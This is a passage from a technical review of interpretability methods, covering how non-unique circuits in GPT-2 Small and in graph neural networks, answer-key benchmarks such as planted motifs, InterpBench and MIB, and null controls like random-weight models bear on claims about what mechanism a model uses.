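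The results depend on testing exactly the edges that the search selected. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of a component if the circuit contains even one of them. Doing so in these experiments raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

In both studies, a small set of shared edges is nearly enough for the task. The studies differ mainly in how they interpret the remaining edges. Chen, Jin and colleagues treat circuits with different edges as competing mechanisms, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues first test whether those edges have different functions.

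### Seven choices and thousands of circuits

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 Small in 15,840 ways by varying seven analysis choices, including the ablation method, the evaluation metric and the size threshold. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the selection rule. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement that a company might file under the European Union's AI Act, for example that the behaviour depends on a few components in late layers.

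Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late layers. Using the same evaluation metric throughout reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%. Much of the remaining disagreement came from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Among circuits of equal size, statements about layers alone still differed 27.1% of the time, though statements about random circuits differed more often.

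Differences in circuit size also complicate the finding that the median pair of circuits had an overlap of only 4%. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit has an overlap of 0.1% with it. About 18% of the pairs combined these two sizes, so their overlap could not exceed 0.1%.

Mahale argues against the view that the circuits share one mechanism, using Cohen's kappa to show that they do not behave interchangeably from prompt to prompt. Kappa is 1 when two circuits succeed on exactly the same prompts and 0 when their successes coincide only as often as their accuracies predict. It was 0.015 overall and below 0.05 at every size.

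Low kappa is weaker evidence that the circuits use different mechanisms. The smallest circuits were right only about half the time, so many of their successes were probably guesses. The largest were right about 95% of the time, so kappa depends on whether their few errors fall on the same prompts. Different ablations can also disturb the same mechanism in different ways and cause different errors. Testing one circuit under two ablations would show how low kappa can be when the circuit stays the same. Miller and colleagues showed that changing the ablation can also change what the circuit has to explain. Bayat Makou and colleagues, by contrast, used the same method for every frequency band.

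### Every subset of twelve neurons

Redundancy also affects claims about groups of neurons. The company Goodfire reported that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested how much of such a group is needed, using smaller models and newly selected groups of 12 neurons. A group of 12 has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

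The questions had two steps, such as identifying the main character of *The Lion King* and then answering a question about him. Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from a prompt that asked only the first step. Across three models, this led to a preference for the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of random neurons never had this effect. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B.

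In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer originally led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where the lead was larger. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation.

A simple sum could produce the same pattern, so separate subsets that change the answer don't have to be separate mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 1. If the lead is just under 4, any four neurons can reverse the answer, so there are three separate groups. If the lead is just under 8, it takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must overlap. In the experiments, adding up the effects of single neurons and rescaling the total predicted the effects of subsets fairly well, explaining 84% to 90% of the variation.

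### A circuit, the circuit or a family

These studies disagree partly about what counts as a mechanism. Nodes A and B in the OR network do exactly the same thing on every input, so they would pass a transfer test and have a kappa of 1. They are still two pathways, and disabling one leaves the other working. A circuit can contain either node if the goal is to predict the model's answers, but someone who wants to remove the behaviour has to disable both.

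A more direct test would be to ablate the edges unique to each of two circuits, first separately and then together, while the rest of the model runs. If only the joint ablation damages the output, the circuits are redundant, as in an OR gate. If the separate effects add up to the joint effect, the circuits contribute additively to the output.

The evidence supports calling a subgraph "a sufficient circuit" if it works on new prompts and the researcher states the ablation, metric and tolerance. This claim remains true even if someone finds another circuit, but it doesn't establish that the full model relies on the first.

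Calling a result "the circuit" also implies that no comparable alternative exists. A single search cannot show this, even if the circuit passes a necessity test, because some methods return different circuits when only the random seed or search order changes. Researchers would at least need to search again with a penalty on the edges already found, and fail to find another circuit of similar size and faithfulness. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, Chen, Jin and colleagues easily found such alternatives under zero ablation, although the alternatives shared a small core.

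A family of circuits is usually the safer description. It lists the edges that appear in every search and the groups of edges that can replace one another. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping the edges that appear in most searches, which works for their copying task because those edges are nearly sufficient. The same rule could fail in the OR network. If half the searches return A and half return B, neither node has a majority and the combined circuit is empty. Researchers should therefore test whether the common edges are sufficient on their own. If they are not, the description has to include the alternatives, which for the OR network means "A or B".

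## Known answers and null controls

If several circuits reproduce a behaviour equally well, faithfulness cannot show which one the model uses. Researchers therefore also test their methods on models whose mechanism they think they know, or compare a circuit with a control in which there is nothing to find. GNN researchers have relied on known answers since GNNExplainer, and have learned that even answers they designed themselves can be wrong.

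### Planted motifs

Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on synthetic graphs that contain planted patterns called motifs. One motif is a house with five nodes and six edges, in which four nodes form a square and the fifth is the roof. Researchers attach copies of the house to a random graph and train a GNN to predict which part of a house, if any, each node belongs to. They count an explanation as correct if it picks out the six edges of the node's house.

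This assumes that the GNN used the whole house and nothing else, but the researchers know only how they assigned the labels. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) points out that the house's triangle or square alone can be enough for the right prediction. If the GNN uses only the triangle, an explainer that correctly returns those three edges has a recall of 0.5, while one that wrongly returns the whole house gets a perfect score.

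### Where the answer key goes wrong

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber et al., 2021) describes five pitfalls of such answer keys. One is redundant evidence, where the motif contains more than the GNN needs, as the house does. *DT+GNN* (2022), which builds a GNN from readable decision trees, gives another example from a dataset of trees with cycles attached. The GNN finds nodes with two neighbours and then the nodes next to them. This is enough to tell a cycle from a tree, so the GNN never traces the whole cycle.

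A bias term, a constant that a GNN adds to a class's score whatever the input, causes a different problem. When *DT+GNN*'s model had to tell graphs with a house from graphs with a cycle, it learned only what a house is and answered "cycle" by default. Suppose "cycle" always scores 1, and "house" scores 3 if there is a house and 0 otherwise. Deleting the cycle leaves the scores at 1 and 0, so no edge explains the answer, yet the answer key gives the cycle as the explanation. *GNNInterpreter* (Wang and Shen, 2022) points out that no explanation of a single prediction can be faithful in this case. Its method instead generates a graph that gives a class the highest possible score while resembling that class's training graphs inside the GNN. If the graph for "cycle" contains no cycle, the GNN probably hasn't learned what a cycle is.

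A method can also find the known answer without using the GNN. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) mentions personalised PageRank, which ranks nodes by how often they are visited by a random walk that keeps returning to the node being explained. The neighbours of a node in a house motif are mostly in the same house, so this trivial method finds much of the motif. On synthetic benchmarks, it did better than the explainers that Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022) compared in *GraphFramEx*.

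The last two pitfalls concern the GNN itself. A GNN with poor accuracy may follow some other rule, in which case the explainer is marked down for the GNN's mistakes. A GNN's design can also force it to use edges outside the motif. In GCN, for example, an edge between the house motif and the rest of the graph raises a node's degree, which weakens messages inside the house. The prediction depends on that edge, but including it in the explanation is scored as an error.

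### Better GNN benchmarks

Faber and colleagues proposed three replacement tasks, which their code calls infection, community and saturation. If a GNN has to predict a node's distance from an infected node, and only one shortest path exists, every edge on that path matters, which leaves little room for redundant evidence. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) introduced ShapeGGen, a graph generator designed to avoid redundant explanations, trivial explanations and weak GNNs. However, a generator controls only the data and cannot guarantee what a GNN learns from them.

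Zhao et al. (2023), in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, tested PGExplainer on a GNN they had deliberately trained to be biased. In their MixMotif data, each kind of motif tends to come with a particular kind of base graph, so the GNN can learn to rely on the base graph. PGExplainer still highlighted the motif, much as it did for a GNN trained on unbiased data. The usual scoring, which treats the motif as the correct answer, would have counted this as a success. Zhao et al. count it as a failure because a good explanation should expose the bias, but they don't know how far the GNN relied on the base graph.

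Another check compares an explanation's fidelity with how well it matches the answer key. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) argues that if one is high and the other low, the GNN has probably learned something other than the planted rule. This doesn't always follow, because in a GNN that sums its messages, even the correct motif can have low fidelity just because it has few nodes.

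### The IOI circuit as an answer key

Conmy et al. and Bian et al. scored their methods partly by how much of the IOI circuit they recovered. This reference circuit at least comes from the trained model rather than the labels. But it omits the MLP blocks and performs worse than the full model, so a method that found a real component that Wang et al. missed would be scored as less precise. Bayat Makou et al. also cite evidence that the IOI circuit fails systematically on some ordinary inputs, and that circuits for individual IOI prompts fall into several families.

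A good circuit is still a poor answer key if other circuits are equally good. Rai and colleagues found an overlap of 0.58 between circuits from two halves of the same prompts. At that overlap, two circuits of equal size each contain 73% of the other's edges, so using one as the answer key would mark 27% of the other's edges as errors, although the same method found both. A safer answer key would contain only edges that appear in most searches. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that such edges recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy on subject–verb agreement in five models, as they had on copying.

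### Building the circuit into the model

Researchers can know which mechanism a transformer uses if they write it themselves. Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles a program into the weights of a transformer. The program is written in RASP, a language whose basic operations correspond to operations that attention heads and MLP blocks can perform. In the X-Proportion program, for instance, an MLP block marks whether each character is "x", and an attention head averages the marks so far. The compiler builds in both parts, so researchers know they are there, but which edges count as necessary still depends on the type of ablation.

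Compiled weights differ greatly from trained ones, so InterpBench (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) trains new transformers to follow the same programs. During training, the procedure replaces a component's activation with its value on another input. It rewards the transformer when a swap inside the circuit changes the output as the same swap would change the program's output, and when a swap outside the circuit changes nothing. The trained transformer keeps the known circuit but has more natural weights. When Tan and colleagues applied the procedure to 30 more programs, only 8 of the transformers passed their check.

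These models lack much of what makes circuits hard to find in language models. They are small, they have no normalisation layers, and each learns one program instead of many tasks that share the same components. The training also discourages backup heads, because swapping a circuit component has to change the output, and a backup would prevent that. A method could therefore score well on InterpBench but miss half of a redundant mechanism in GPT-2 Small. For ordinary transformers, Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a circuit that is unique or provably correct.

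### Scoring without an answer key

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published in 2025, mostly does without known circuits for language models. A method ranks the model's edges, and MIB measures the faithfulness $f$ of circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. If $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

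$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task better. The circuit–model difference (CMD) measures any departure from the model's behaviour and is ideally 0. If faithfulness is 0.9 over half the range of circuit sizes and 1.1 over the other half, CPR is 1.0 and CMD is 0.1. Both metrics are integrals over circuit size, and they give most of their weight to large circuits. Circuits with less than 1% of the edges, the size many researchers are looking for, make up only 1% of the range.

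*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang et al., 2025) reports the standings of a competition held in November 2025. The tasks were IOI on GPT-2 Small and a small Qwen model, and multiple-choice questions on the Qwen model. Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods, either by averaging their edge scores or by starting Edge Pruning from EAP-IG scores.

| Method | CPR, IOI on GPT-2 Small | Average CPR | Average CMD |
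|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 1.89 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Average of three EAP variants | 2.11 | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG | 2.37 | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Average of the EAP variants and Edge Pruning | 2.43 | 1.83 | 0.03 |

The last method scored best on CPR but tied with plain EAP-IG on CMD. Mondorf and colleagues tuned Edge Pruning's settings to minimise CMD minus CPR on validation data, so part of the gain may come from fitting the benchmark.

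A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits' margin in favor of the right name was, on average, more than twice the model's. Their average distance from 1 is therefore at least 1.43, which rules out a CMD near zero, so the two scores must come from different circuits. Presumably CPR uses edges that raise the right answer's score, and CMD uses edges with a large effect in either direction. A high CPR shows that a method can find the helpful parts of a model, perhaps by leaving out parts that work against the answer. CMD is closer to the usual sense of faithfulness.

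### Circuits in a GNN that runs a known algorithm

Circuit methods have also moved from transformers to GNNs. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) looks for circuits in GNNs trained to carry out textbook algorithms. These circuits consist of the GNN's neurons and weights, not edges in the input graph. Every node of the input runs the same neurons, so MINAR computes EAP or EAP-IG scores at each node and averages them. The corrupted input keeps the graph's nodes and edges and changes only the numbers attached to them. MINAR then builds the circuit from complete paths between input and output, which rules out dead ends. Jesse He and Gal Mishne worked on both this paper and the study of GNNExplainer's edge gradients.

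The first case study uses Bellman–Ford, an algorithm for finding the shortest distance from a source node to every other node. At each step, node $v$ updates its distance to

$$d_v \leftarrow \min_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} \big(d_u + w_{uv}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of its neighbours and $w_{uv}$ the length of an edge. With neighbours at distances 2 and 5, along edges of length 4 and 2, the new distance is the smaller of 6 and 7. He and colleagues trained a two-layer GNN to perform two such steps, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a GNN trained this way must learn the algorithm, and had predicted a circuit of 10 weights.

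MINAR found exactly those 10 among 18,240. Each layer has five, two to read a distance and an edge length and three to pass on the sum. On its own, the circuit had a test loss of 0.0545, compared with 0.0578 for the full GNN. Removing it raised the loss to about 21,871, but the loss divides the true distance by the predicted one, so it becomes very large whenever predictions are near zero.

This test was easy. Ranking the weights by size, without running the GNN, found the same circuit, presumably because the penalty had already removed nearly everything else. Personalised PageRank similarly finds the house without using a GNN. The circuit also depends on the stage of training at which the researcher looks for it. The full GNN worked well on new graphs after about 1,000 passes through the training data, but the final 10 weights worked alone only after about 3,000. Until then, the GNN needed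 a larger circuit.

He and colleagues then trained a GNN to also predict whether the source can reach a node in two steps, a breadth-first search task. For this task, MINAR found a circuit of 11 weights that was almost identical to the Bellman–Ford circuit. The reachability output is −0.29 times an internal value that represents distance, plus 2.65, so the GNN answers "reachable" when that value is below about 9. This shortcut made no errors on the test set, so accuracy could not have revealed it. Scoring against an answer key that listed a separate breadth-first circuit would have counted this correct result as wrong. With the circuit removed, a bias term makes the GNN call every node reachable, which is right 82% of the time.

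In the second case study, one GNN with 99,712 edges in its computation graph learned seven algorithms, and no theory predicted the circuits. Judged by a combination of necessity and sufficiency, EAP, EAP-IG and a simple gradient baseline found better circuits on most tasks than ranking edges by weight size did. The gradient baseline often beat the other two. Circuits overlapped strongly among the three algorithms that use edge weights, and among depth-first search and the two tasks that usually rely on it. The contrast in overlap between related and unrelated tasks is better evidence than overlap alone, since ranking by weight size gives every task the same circuit. The GNN was only 36% accurate on depth-first search on test graphs, so its circuit for that task cannot show how a GNN runs the algorithm.

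### Random circuits of equal size

A researcher without a known answer can still test whether a circuit does better than chance. The simplest control is to compare it with random circuits that have the same number of edges. If 99 random circuits all score below the real one, the p-value is $1/100$. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if the real circuit were another random draw.

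Most searches pass this test easily. A circuit of 1,000 edges keeps 3.1% of GPT-2 Small's graph, so a random circuit of that size contains every edge of a given three-edge path only about 3 times in 100,000. Almost any circuit that connects the input to the output will outperform a random one. A stronger control would use random circuits made of complete paths, with the same number of edges in each layer as the real circuit. Passing either test shows that the search found better edges than chance would, but, as with MechRL's controls, it doesn't rule out hindsight bias.

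*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduced formal tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. Of six circuits from earlier work, those built into a model met these criteria, while those found in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite the work as evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity.

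No small circuit matches its model exactly, so a test for exact equality will reject every such circuit if it uses enough prompts. With few prompts, a circuit may pass only because the test could not detect the difference. Researchers should therefore report the size of the difference as well as whether the circuit passed.

### Models with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. The paper proposes a similar check for interpretability: run the whole method on copies of the model with random weights. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the explanation's score on the trained model and $T_b$ the score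 on random copy $b$ out of $B$, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible value is $1/21$, or 0.048, so even a small number can give a significant result.

The paper's three experiments use probes, simple models trained to predict something from a network's activations. On sentiment, probes on every layer of pretrained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies. On parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. In the third experiment, probes on Pythia-160M predicted the location of places from their names. Probes on the word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and probes still explained 38% after the embeddings passed through random layers. Probes on the trained model's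 final layers did significantly better than those on the random layers. Comparing a probe only with guessing therefore credits the trained layers with information that was already in the words. Similarly, masks on a random BERT encoder could label parts of speech.

None of these experiments searches for a circuit, and a circuit search on a random model needs a different target. A transformer with random weights has almost no preference between "Mary" and "John" on any prompt, so normalised faithfulness divides by a number close to zero and can take almost any value. KL divergence from the random model's own output doesn't work either, because clean and corrupted prompts produce nearly the same predictions, so even an empty circuit looks faithful. Searching the random copy for a circuit that matches the trained model's output avoids both problems.

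Other controls narrow down what the learned weights contribute. Randomising one block while leaving the rest of the model intact tests whether that block's learned weights matter, and testing a partly trained copy shows whether the result depends on later training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing such tests a low bar, because a circuit can pass them and still be only one of several. In the OR network, forcing B to 1 when the input is 0 makes the full network output 1, while a circuit that contains only A still predicts 0.
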